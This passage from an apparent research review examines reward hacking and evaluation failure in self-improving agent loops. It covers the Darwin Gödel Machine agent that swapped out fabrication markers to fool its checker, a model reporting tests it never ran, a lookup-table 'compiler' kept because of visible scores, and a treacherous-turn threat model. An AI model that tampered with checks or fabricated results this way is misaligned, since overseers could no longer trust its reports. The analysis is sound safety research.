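Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which randomising the order of the trials was enough to stop the cheating. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learned during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, and networks evolved that ignored the objects and reversed the last outcome. Shuffling the order stopped this because the networks had exploited nothing else. In Avida, the forbidden computation was itself advantageous, so selection still favoured finding another way past the test after one was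 removed.

*Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) counts Ofria's experiment as a real case of a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well in a controlled environment and shows its true aims only when people can no longer stop it. The outward pattern matches, but Bostrom had in mind a system clever enough to realise that good behaviour would get it released, and Avida's short programs had no such understanding. Apparently, the pattern can arise without intelligence if a test keeps deleting the programs it catches.

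DGM lacks one of the conditions that favored Avida programs that behaved differently during the test. An Avida program gained offspring in the population, and the test could only hurt its chances. A DGM agent gains offspring through the test, so acting differently elsewhere brings it no extra descendants. Designers could unintentionally restore the missing condition by adding a separate safety test that discards any agent caught deleting files without permission, while the coding score still rewarded whatever solves the most tasks. If deleting files helped with the tasks, the most successful agents would be those that did so during coding tasks but not during the safety test. This is an inference from Avida, and Zhang and colleagues report no such case.

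### Programs that changed what the evaluator read

In another GenProg experiment, a program scored well if its output was close to the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, but inspection showed that they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran, and without those files the test gave every program full marks.

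The deletion gave every program full marks, so the program that made it gained no lead over the others. When all scores are equal, score no longer affects which programs leave offspring, the selection term of the Price equation is zero for every trait, and improvement stops. People notice that quickly. A program that could falsify only its own result would be more dangerous, because it would gain on the others and pass the trick to its offspring.

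DGM produced such a program in a side experiment on a fault in its underlying model. When its input becomes very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes writes out a tool call and the tool's output as plain text, without calling the tool. In one log it reported that six tests of Django's database shell had passed, when it had run none of them. Sakana AI explains that the log then becomes part of the model's input, so the agent continues as if its changes had passed. The company calls this reward hacking, which seems a loose use of the term, because SWE-bench runs its own tests and an invented result doesn't raise the agent's score there.

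Zhang and colleagues used DGM to try to reduce these fabrications. They ran it for 150 rounds and tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks, reasoning that a model that fabricates in one task will probably do so in others. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log free of fabricated tool use. It could earn up to one more for using tools in every call to the model, but only if its log had no fabrications. The agent's score was its average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

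To help detect fabrications, each agent's code wrote markers into the record whenever a tool really ran. If the model imitated the record instead of calling a tool, the markers would appear in its own text, where a checking function looked for them. The agents could not see this function while they edited themselves, and they were instructed not to change the markers. However, the code that wrote the markers was part of each agent, so the agents could change it.

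The agent labelled node 96 scored 1.67, or five of six possible points. Agents in its lineage first improved the logging of tool calls to detect fabrications better, then tried various remedies. One remedy removed a fabricated call from the model's text when the agent determined that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues regard node 96 as free of hacking. That is reasonable, since a deleted fabrication can't mislead the agent later. Still, the remedy is close to hacking, because it also deletes the text that the checker searches.

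Node 114 reached a score of 2.0 after only two edits. In the second, the agent replaced the markers with a record in a different format. With no markers left to detect, the checker reported complete success, although the underlying problem remained.

A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which would pass for ordinary tidying. The edit alone therefore doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the checker or did so by accident while reorganising code. The model had been told to leave the markers alone, which makes an accident less likely, though models also overlook instructions. The difference doesn't matter for selection, because the score was the same either way.

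Hiding the checking functions keeps an agent from reading them and planning around them, but it doesn't stop an agent that can rewrite their input. Zhang and colleagues write that hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, but they give no rates or number of runs, so how much hiding them helps is unknown. Sakana AI says only that the system removed the markers "in some cases".

The checker had the same weakness as GenProg's sorting test, since both counted the absence of detectable errors as success. The sorting test accepted an empty list because it had no numbers out of order, and the checker accepted a text without markers because it had no detectable fabrications. A stricter checker could have compared the agent's statements with its own list of the tools that ran, kept outside the agent's code where Node 114's edit would not have affected it. Zhang and colleagues raise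 a broader version of this idea, in which a part of the system that the agent cannot modify can evaluate and halt the rest.

The run shows how a cheat can arise but not how it spreads, since Zhang and colleagues do not discuss any descendants of node 114. DGM's rule for choosing parents would help a cheat spread, because an agent that cheated its way to just below full marks would be more likely to be chosen than one that did not cheat, scored lower and had the same number of working children.

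### Comparing agents with their ancestors

According to Sakana AI, node 114 was easy to catch because the archive preserves every change along a lineage, so people could look up what the edit had done. This method depends on somebody reading the edits. Ofria's lineage comparison measured what the programs did and automatically removed those that failed, so nobody had to read the changes.

Ofria's method does not carry over directly to an agent loop. Ofria wanted copying rates to stay level, so any increase was a violation. An agent loop is meant to raise the score, so removing every agent that outscored its ancestors would prevent any improvement. The comparison would have to track something that should not increase, such as how often an agent edits files unrelated to its task or reports tests that it never ran.

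The method can detect slow drift in such a habit. A habit that becomes 1% more frequent with each generation looks much the same in parent and child, but after 70 generations it is twice as frequent as in the first agent. The method also makes rare habits easier to find. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of tasks, a test on 60 tasks has a 45% chance of showing it at least once. Testing five successive versions with the same habit on 60 tasks each raises that chance to 95%. And if the measurements come from ordinary work instead of a special test, an agent gains little by behaving well only in the test. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) would be a partial example of this approach, since it tracks reward hacking along a lineage on tasks outside the selection benchmark.

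Checking whether scores rise along a lineage would not catch a faulty scoring rule. The speeds of Sims's falling creatures would have climbed much as they would for creatures learning to walk. Flagging sudden jumps would not help much either, because it would often raise false alarms. Most of ELITE's gain came in a single generation, through legitimate improvements.

Tampering is a harder problem because an evaluator has to learn from a record whether an agent ran a test, and the agent's own code may write that record. If the comparison had relied on the same markers as the checker, node 114 would have looked like the most honest member of its family. Ofria had less of this difficulty because programs gained their advantage by copying themselves, and a program that copies itself faster does leave more copies.

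Comparing an agent with its ancestors also misses anything the first agent already did. Claude's fabricated tool calls came from the model, so they were present from the start, and the comparison would not flag a lineage that kept fabricating at the same rate. Detecting this requires comparing agents with a fixed standard as well as with their ancestors.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a new version. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) argues that rules for self-improving AI often depend on whether anyone has retrained the model, and that audits should also follow changes to the scaffold. The paper proposes an experiment to test this argument but does not run it. Node 114 supports at least the practical point, because it ran on the same frozen model as its parent and an audit of the weights alone would have found no change.

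### Anecdotes without a base rate

These cases can't be used to estimate how often evasion happens. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions to a call for anecdotes, and they call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred. Some evasions also go unreported, because researchers tend to fix the fault, repeat the experiment and publish only the repeat. And the stories cover only evasions that somebody noticed, often because a result looked absurd or was too good to believe. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners to find out how common such surprises are, though a survey would still depend on what people remember and report.

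The evidence from DGM has the same gap, because Zhang and colleagues document one tampering agent from a single run and do not say how many others tampered. To measure a rate, researchers need a second, stricter evaluator that judges the same work. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) pairs a leaky evaluator with a strict one in this way, and *SpecBench* (2026) includes counts of how often coding agents raise a proxy score without improving at the real task.

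## Overfitting to the score, and scores the agent cannot see

A loop's scores can rise without its agents getting better, even if none of them cheats. An agent's score depends partly on luck, because a benchmark contains only some of the possible tasks and a language model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. A loop that keeps the highest scorers therefore selects partly for luck, and the winner's score tends to overstate its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

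### The best of eighty equal agents

Suppose that a loop produces 80 equally good agents and tests each one on 60 tasks. Every agent has a 50% chance of solving any given task. The scores will scatter around 50% with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{60}}\approx 0.065$$

or 6.5 percentage points. The largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.43 standard errors above the mean. The best agent will therefore score about 66%, and anyone who looks only at the best score will see a gain of 16 points where there was none.

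Sixteen points is the upper end for this case, because real benchmarks contain some tasks that nearly every agent solves and some that almost none does, and these add little noise. If every agent solves 20 of the 60 tasks, no agent solves another 20, and the remaining 20 are a matter of chance, the standard error falls to 3.7 points and the expected excess falls to 9 points.

Luck of this size can't explain the whole rise in DGM's main experiment. The starting agent solved 20% of the tasks. Among eighty copies of it, the best would have scored about 33% by luck, while the real run reached 50%. But a reported gain of 5 or 10 points on 60 tasks may be luck alone.

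In a real loop the agents also differ in ability, so the winner is usually both lucky and good. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the two with an equation that animal breeders have long used:

$$R=h^2S,\qquad h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

The selected agent's expected lead over the average in true ability is R = h²S, where S is its lead in measured score and h² = s²/(s² + e²). Here s is the standard deviation of true ability among the agents, and e is the standard deviation due to luck. If s is 5 points and e is 6.5 points for a group of 80 agents, h² is about 0.37. The selected agent will appear to be 20 points better than the average agent but will really be about 7 points better.

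### More tasks, retests and lower bounds

The error that luck adds to a score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. With 240 tasks instead of 60, the standard error halves to 3.2 points, and the top scorer among 80 equally able agents scores about 8 points above its true ability instead of 16. A longer test also makes it more likely that the winner is one of the better agents. If abilities vary by 5 points, as before, the winner on 240 tasks scores 14 points above the average agent, and 10 of those points reflect real ability.

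The drawback is cost. Ren and colleagues point out that testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N runs, and that schemes that give promising candidates more tests only redistribute this expense. In the DGM experiment, testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing it on 240 would have cost about $1,400.

Retesting only the winner takes much less compute. If the loop makes no further choice based on the second score, that score has no upward bias, and the winner from the example would average 50% on it. The bias returns if the loop chooses again. If it retests the ten best agents and picks the one with the best new score, that score will exceed the agent's true score by about 10 points. A retest on the same tasks removes only the luck of the individual run. An agent that happens to suit those 60 tasks will do well on them again, so detecting this requires new tasks.

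A loop can also rank agents by a cautious estimate, such as the score minus two standard errors, which helps when agents have taken tests of different lengths. An agent that solved 7 of 10 tasks scores 70%, with a lower bound of 41%. One that solved 120 of 200 scores only 60%, but it ranks higher because its lower bound is 53%. When all agents take the same 60 tasks, subtracting a margin hardly changes their order, though it can stop the loop from accepting a small gain. The margin has to grow with the number of candidates. With 80 agents, for a 95% chance that no agent's lower bound exceeds its true ability, the loop must subtract about 3.2 standard errors, or 21 points, which lowers the lucky winner's score from 66% to 45%.

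### Inflated scores in running loops

Hu and Tang measured the inflation in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. The models sorted questions by type, sorted messages from bank customers, and solved school mathematics problems. In each generation, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a fixed selection set. When that set had 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

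Most rewrites made the instruction worse. The first often improved on the one-sentence starting instruction, but only 4 to 39% of later ones improved on the version they would have replaced. A newer model that started from an already good instruction had little left to gain. With 16 items, its loops' reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on the two sorting tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Results were similar for GEPA, a method that evolves prompts. When it started from its own best program and selected on 16 items, the reported gains were 25 points on both sorting tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

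Once a loop adopts a version that scored well by luck, later versions have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call the possible result lock-in, which may keep out small real improvements as well as harmful changes. Drawing new test items for every generation removes the lucky version's unfair advantage, but in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried this, the final gain was no larger.

Stricter rules for accepting changes were not a general remedy either. On the question-sorting task, a loop that used a standard significance test achieved 7 to 12 points less real improvement than one that accepted any apparent gain. Two more elaborate rules also failed to beat accepting any apparent gain over whole runs, apparently because missing good changes did more harm than accepting some bad ones.

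Correcting the reported scores was easier than correcting the loop. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This used a tenth of the resources of the search and removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. Their loops edited instructions, not agent code. Runs vary more when loops edit code, so the inflation could well be larger there for a test of the same length.

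### How a hidden test set wears out

Even when an agent cannot see the test tasks, each decision to keep or reject a version based on its score carries a little information about those tasks into the next round. After enough rounds, the surviving version fits those tasks better than it fits other tasks of the same kind. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that the usual statistical guarantees assume the system under test is independent of the test set, which stops being true once feedback from the set has influenced the choice of system.

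An experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a paper on benchmarking agents that operate computers, shows an extreme case of overfitting. A coding agent searched for a method that would choose 32 of 107 tasks and use a model's results on those 32 to predict its score on all 107. The agent had results from six models and, after each attempt, learned only the average prediction error. Over 34 methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, whose results stayed hidden, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. With only six models to fit, the search had found a method that worked for those six. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes a similar failure in loops where language models write programs. The code itself comes to depend on the test, even though nobody prompted the model to cheat.

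*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces REUSE, an acceptance rule that accounts for this dependence. The search receives only the decision, never a score, which limits the number of possible sequences of decisions after a given number of rounds. REUSE sets its standard of evidence as if it had tested the candidates that each of these sequences would have led to. For example, with eight candidates per round, there are 43,008 possible sequences with three acceptances in the first nine rounds. REUSE therefore requires stronger evidence as the run goes on. In return, it guarantees with a chosen probability, such as 95%, that every change it accepts during the run is a real improvement.

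Sun and colleagues tested the rule on loops in which a small language model adjusted a program that classifies forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 test examples. Over 30 runs, a loop that always took the best apparent improvement accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 brought no improvement on a large held-out set. A loop that chose parents as DGM does accepted about 190 changes, of which 34 brought no improvement. REUSE accepted about 96 changes, all of them real improvements. Final accuracy rose by 7.02 points under REUSE and 7.04 under the first loop, so in this case the false acceptances did almost no lasting damage, and the main benefit of REUSE was a reliable record of progress.

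A guarantee like this is hard to meet on a small benchmark. A typical DGM edit changed the outcome of about 13 tasks, fixing 7 and breaking 6. At a 5% error level, even with a single candidate in the first round, REUSE would accept an edit that changed 13 outcomes only if it fixed at least 11 of them. It would reject an edit that fixed 9 and broke 4, a gain of about 8 percentage points on 60 tasks.

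Large test sets lose their reliability slowly when they are reused. Researchers have reused some vision benchmarks for years, and replications with new images mostly preserved the ranking of the models, though not their exact accuracy. A study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which teams submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard, found little severe overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found the same for AI research agents on eight datasets, most with validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as agents that received full scores. A new agent could also largely reproduce the results from a 32-token description (tokens are words or parts of words), which is too short to hold much detail about particular test examples.

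The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. The possible error also depends on the size of the validation set. For a search of 50 attempts with seven improvements, the paper's statistical bound on the error is 4.7 points with 5,000 examples and about 43 points with 60 tasks. Agent benchmarks are closer to the smaller size because each task requires a long and expensive run.

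### A rising score and a falling ability

Larger samples and secret tasks do not help if the agent is tested under the wrong conditions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent's measured score can rise in every round of a loop while the agent gets worse each time, even without luck or cheating.

In their construction, a time limit is enough to make the measured score rise while the agent's true ability falls. The agent starts out able to solve all 60 tasks, but too slowly for any to count, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes one slow solution fast enough to count and breaks another slow one. After the first update, the measured score is 1 and the agent can solve 59 tasks given enough time. After 30 updates, both numbers are 30. A loop that accepts exactly the changes that raise the measured score accepts all 30 updates, even though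 the test measures the score without error each time.

The proof shows that such a decline is possible, but not that it is common. Few developers would start with an agent that solves every task, but too late. Most loops do limit time or money, though, and both limits favor agents that give up on slow, difficult tasks to save effort for the rest. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the smaller limit for routine rounds and occasionally retesting with a larger one, which would reveal the lost abilities. It is an open question how fast a decline could grow if the agent writing the updates adapted to the retesting schedule.

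### Visible features and hidden combinations

Hidden tests can also differ in kind from the visible ones. Weco AI, a company that develops AI research agents, published the benchmark *SpecBench* in May 2026. It has 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test may do both in one query. The benchmark's measure of reward hacking is the gap

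$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

between the two pass rates.

Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Large gaps between the two scores were more common on large programs. The 90th percentile of the gap (the value that one run in ten exceeds) grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size according to the paper's abstract, and by 27 according to its body. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

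The clearest case of selection came from writing a C compiler. One search produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table and dropped the compiler because it selected programs by their visible score.

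None of the three search strategies tested avoided the problem. A tree search called AIDE builds on the best-scoring program so far, a second method keeps revising one program, and a third does the same but also remembers the best version. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points with all three. With AIDE, Codex got its highest hidden score, but another agent, OpenCode, had its largest gap. Longer searches did not close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. An earlier study by the same group, included in the paper's appendix, found a clearer trend when agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The share of tasks with a gain on the visible measure but none in realistic use rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

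More thorough visible tests had mixed effects too. When they included combinations of features, the gap on one database task shrank from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to meet many requirements in closely connected code.

The paper treats any positive gap as a sign of gaming, but ordinary bugs would also produce one. Suppose that each feature works 95% of the time, that faults are independent, and that a hidden test needs five features. The program would pass 95% of the visible tests and 77% of the hidden ones, a gap of 18 points without any gaming. Larger programs have more features to combine, so part of the gap's growth with code size may have the same cause. The paper's own inspection of the programs supports this reading. Deliberate exploits were rare, and the usual failure was a set of features that worked separately but shared no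 common design. Weaker models, which one would expect to make more unintentional mistakes, also had larger gaps.

A C compiler that Claude wrote under human supervision had a gap of 14.5 points, even though nobody had tuned it on this benchmark. It correctly compiled over 97% of the valid programs in the combination tests but often accepted invalid ones, because the tests used to develop it contained no invalid programs. A small gap can also be misleading, since a program that passes no tests has a gap of zero.

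Δ measures how far the visible score overstates performance. Finding out how often agents cheat also requires reading the code to learn what caused each gap.

### AIDE² and its private score

In September 2026, Weco AI reported on AIDE², a loop that selects research agents by a score they cannot see. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes it as two nested searches. In the inner search, a research agent receives code and a measurable goal, such as training a more accurate model. It edits the code repeatedly, guided by a public score, and finally submits one solution. The evaluator tests this solution on private data, and the agent's grade is its average private result over all tasks. In the outer search, another agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one so far. The new version replaces the previous best only if it earns a higher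 grade.

Every agent had the same dollar budget for a given task, covering both language model use and running its solutions, so a higher grade couldn't come from spending more. The tasks included machine learning, contest problems that call for good approximate solutions, and improvements to other agents' scaffolds. The agents under test all ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The rewriting agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and used the scaffold of Weco AI's own product, the result of two years of human engineering.

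One eight-day run produced 99 rewrites. The loop accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the company's product scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had a better public score than the agent they would have replaced, so selecting on the public score instead of the private one would have favoured many of them. Some of these disagreements between the scores must be noise, but they show that the choice of score affected which agents survived.

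The grade is hidden from the research agents, but the loop selects on it, so it is still subject to the winner's curse. The seven accepted steps raised the grade by about 0.011 on average. The paper regards rejected rewrites that fell 0.004 to 0.007 short as within the noise, so a few of the accepted ones may have passed by luck. It also warns that one false acceptance can misdirect the rest of the search, because every later rewrite builds on the accepted agent.

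Tests on four external benchmarks, which had no influence on the run, are therefore better evidence. The table gives means with one standard error.

| Benchmark and measure | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Company's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, contest performance | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench, percentile (0 to 1) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
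| FML-Bench, improvement | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The later agents beat the starting agent on all four. Their gains over the company's product are clear on ALE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench. Weather forecasting was unlike anything in the selection tasks, but that result comes from one task with three runs per agent. The last two accepted rewrites, at steps 63 and 85, clearly improved performance only on ALE-Bench, although the grade had kept rising.

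Weco AI also repeated two of the tests with $20 per run instead of $5, a kind of check that Moser and colleagues recommend. The final agent kept its lead on ALE-Bench with all three language models. The gains on MLE-Bench were smaller, and with Claude Fable 5 the difference was within the noise. There was no sign that the agent had given up abilities that need a larger budget.

The equal budgets seem to have shaped the agents. The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into every prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent uses a short summary instead, and by the end of a run its prompts were about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts cost less, which leaves money for more attempts. The loop never kept a rewrite that combined several answers by voting, and the rewriting agent repeatedly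 noted that the extra model calls used money that could pay for more search. The final agent also divides its effort among five styles of solution instead of always refining the current best.

To find out whether the loop had produced a better rewriter, Weco AI ran what it calls an ignition test. The agent from step 47 did the rewriting in three new runs of 50 steps, and the company's product did it in three others, all starting from the same research agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with the product. The evolved agent's runs reached their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the others. The paper calls the result inconclusive because there were only three runs each and they differed widely. The evolved agent was not obviously worse at rewriting, but the test gives no evidence of improvement that speeds itself up.

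The private scoring script for one task had a bug that made it crash on every test case if a single one failed. The final agent contains a small patch that prevents this, which the paper describes as the loop repairing the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair was legitimate, but it also helped the agent, which would presumably lose its whole score for that task in a crash. The agent's ability to change how the private scoring ran is more worrying. DGM's node 114 got its perfect score through similar access.

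### Why reward hacking may have fallen

Weco AI gave the agents kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, to optimise. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. Weco AI then inserted the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured the speed there. It counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup.

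The starting agent hacked in about 21 of 38 cases (55%), the agent from step 47 in about 15 (39%), and the final agent in about 12 (32%). The company's product also hacked in about 15 (39%).

A fall from 21 to 12 hacked cases out of 38 could be real, but the evidence is weak. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 45 percentage points. They are not fully independent, because the same kernel can appear in up to three training programs. The strength of the evidence also depends on how individual cases changed. If nine cases went from hacked to clean and none went the other way, chance is an unlikely explanation. If 15 became clean and 6 became hacked, the totals would be the same, but a standard test would not find a significant difference.

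The scoring rule allows other explanations. A kernel that is no faster in isolation never counts as hacked, so an agent could lower its hacking rate by finding fewer speedups. A kernel that crashes in training counts as a hack even if the agent made an honest mistake, a problem SpecBench's gap shares. The starting agent was also a stripped-down version of an older one, so its 55% rate may have been unusually high. The final agent beat the human-engineered product by only about three cases.

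If the fall is real, selection on private scores is one possible cause. An agent that tunes its solutions too closely to the public score gets a lower private score, so habits that favour robust solutions could spread and carry over to kernels. This would fit the contrast with SpecBench, where search on visible scores kept the lookup table. But scoring on private data drawn from the same task can't penalise a shortcut that works equally well on the public and private data, such as one that exploits a mistake in the task's definition.

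A second, much simpler candidate is a fixed instruction that the final agent adds to every prompt that asks for code. It reminds the model that a hidden test will score the solution, and tells it to prefer robust approaches that generalise. This instruction could reduce hacking on kernels by itself. If it did, the language model could already write more honest solutions, and the loop only added a reminder. The effect might then depend on the model believing that a hidden test exists, and might weaken in ordinary use, where there is often none.

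Selection may still have helped by keeping the instruction, but one lineage isn't enough to show this. Claude added the instruction along with other changes, so it could have survived because it raised the grade or because it came with another change that did. The final agent has at least one feature that had no effect, a rule meant to avoid picking solutions with a lucky high score. When Weco AI replayed past runs, the rule never changed which solution the agent chose. The fall in hacking could belong to either the selection term or the transmission term of the Price equation.

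The new search policy may also have helped reduce the hacking. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so an early exploit would become the basis for everything that followed. The final agent keeps several approaches going, and two of its five styles are called "conservative" and "robust_simple". The paper does not identify which of the rewrites reduced the hacking.

Adding the sentence about private scoring to the starting agent, and removing it from the final one, would separate the first two explanations without a new evolutionary run. The paper reports hacking rates for only one lineage, so its 38 cases per agent don't show whether private scores tend to reduce hacking across runs. To test that, researchers would need several runs that select on the private score and several that select on the public one, all with the same starting agent and budgets, and would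 compare the hacking rates of the agents each group produced.

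## Evaluators that change as the agents improve

Even if agents neither cheat nor overfit, a fixed test becomes less useful as they get better at it. If one agent fails 2% of tasks and another fails 4%, the better agent gets the higher score on a 60-task test only about 64% of the time. If the tasks were harder and the two agents failed 30% and 60% of them, the better one would almost always score higher. Selection depends on differences between scores, which become rare when nearly every agent passes nearly every task.

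*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a loop improved an AI agent that writes scientific papers while a fixed AI reviewer decided which papers to accept. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the selection set, so the score could not rise any further. Its approval was also weak evidence of quality, because it agreed with human accept-or-reject decisions only 78% of the time.

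When a benchmark becomes too easy for the agents, people usually build a harder one. Co-evolution automates this by changing the tests or evaluators in response to the agents. The idea comes from biology. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis, that species must keep adapting because their competitors, predators and parasites do. But in an agent loop, a test that keeps changing may drift away from what people wanted to measure.

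### Hillis's sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers in two given positions if they are in the wrong order. Designers want a network that sorts every possible input with as few comparisons as possible. For 16 numbers, they reduced the count from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, tried to evolve such networks in populations of 65,536. Each network carried two copies of its description, as animals carry two copies of their genes. Where the copies agreed, the network got one comparison, and where they differed it got both, so it had between 60 and 120 comparisons in total. All the networks began with the 32 comparisons that most of the best known designs share. A network's score was the share of test inputs it sorted correctly, and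 the better half of each generation produced the next.

The best network from these runs had 65 comparisons. Populations tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations. Much of the testing was also wasted because, after the first few generations, almost every viable network sorted most of the test inputs, so the results hardly separated good networks from mediocre ones.

Hillis then added a second population, the "parasites", each a set of 10 to 20 test inputs. Each network faced the parasite at its own grid location. The network earned points for inputs it sorted correctly, and the parasite for inputs the network got wrong. When many networks shared a flaw, test sets that exposed it spread, and the flaw became a handicap. These runs did not get stuck even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network had 61 comparisons, four fewer than the best without parasites and one more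 than the human record. Each generation also took less computing, because a few tests aimed at the networks' flaws could replace many easy ones.

Hillis reports best results, without averages or the number of runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But anyone can check whether a network works without relying on the parasites. A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort anything, so testing 2¹⁶ = 65,536 inputs is enough for 16 numbers. The parasites' tests were also always fair, since any list of numbers can be sorted and the right answer is known. Few tasks for AI agents have these advantages.

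### Three ways for co-evolution to fail

In selection against a fixed test, a score means the same thing in every generation, whereas in co-evolution it depends on the current opponents. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) traces several well-known failures to this dependence.

Disengagement occurs when one side wins so completely that selection stops. Suppose that each agent and each test has a number, and that an agent passes a test if its number is at least as high as the test's. If the agents range from 10 to 20 and the tests from 50 to 60, every agent fails every test. All the agents then have the same score, so the population drifts at random. Tests numbered 0 to 5 would have the same effect, because every agent would pass them all. Rewarding tests for every failure they cause pushes them towards impossible difficulty, because an impossible test causes the most failures. Cartlidge's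 remedy, "reduced virulence", is to stop giving the highest reward to the tests that defeat the most agents.

Agents and tests can also cycle. Suppose an agent has time to guard against empty inputs or very long ones, but not both. While most tests use empty inputs, agents that guard against them spread. Tests with long inputs then cause more failures and become common, agents switch to guarding against long inputs, and tests with empty inputs return. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, treat such rock-paper-scissors relations as a feature that separates co-evolution from ordinary evolution. These relations can't arise with a fixed score, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A also scores higher than C.

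Finally, both sides can settle into easy agreement, an example of what Cartlidge calls a mediocre stable state. For example, AI reviewers might earn points for agreeing with one another, and AI writers for getting papers accepted. If every reviewer accepts everything, they all have perfect scores, so the scores don't reveal a problem. A reviewer that starts rejecting bad papers loses points.

In co-evolution, scores over time are a poor measure of progress because they can rise when the tests get easier or stay level while both sides improve. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a comparison with something that took no part in the process.

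### Digital Red Queen

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which short programs called warriors run in one shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells. A warrior crashes when it executes an invalid instruction, so warriors write such instructions into cells that their opponents may run. The last warrior running wins. Warriors can also copy themselves or overwrite their own code, because code and data are not kept distinct in memory.

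Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. The process starts with one warrior, and each round evolves a new one that does as well as possible against all the earlier winners:

$$w_t=\arg\max_w\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Fitness}(w;\{w_0,\dots,w_{t-1}\})\big]$$

Here $w_t$ is the winner of round *t*, and the average covers battles with different random starts. A battle between *N* warriors has *N* points, spread evenly over its duration and shared at each moment among the warriors still running. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it ends with 0.5 points and the survivor with 1.5. The score thus rewards both staying alive and crashing opponents. Within a round, the search keeps the best warrior for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes. When Kumar and colleagues kept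 only the best warrior overall, the results were clearly worse.

For comparison, they ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. Between them, the resulting programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human warriors, but a typical one beat or tied only 27.9%. Most had specialised in the one opponent they had evolved against.

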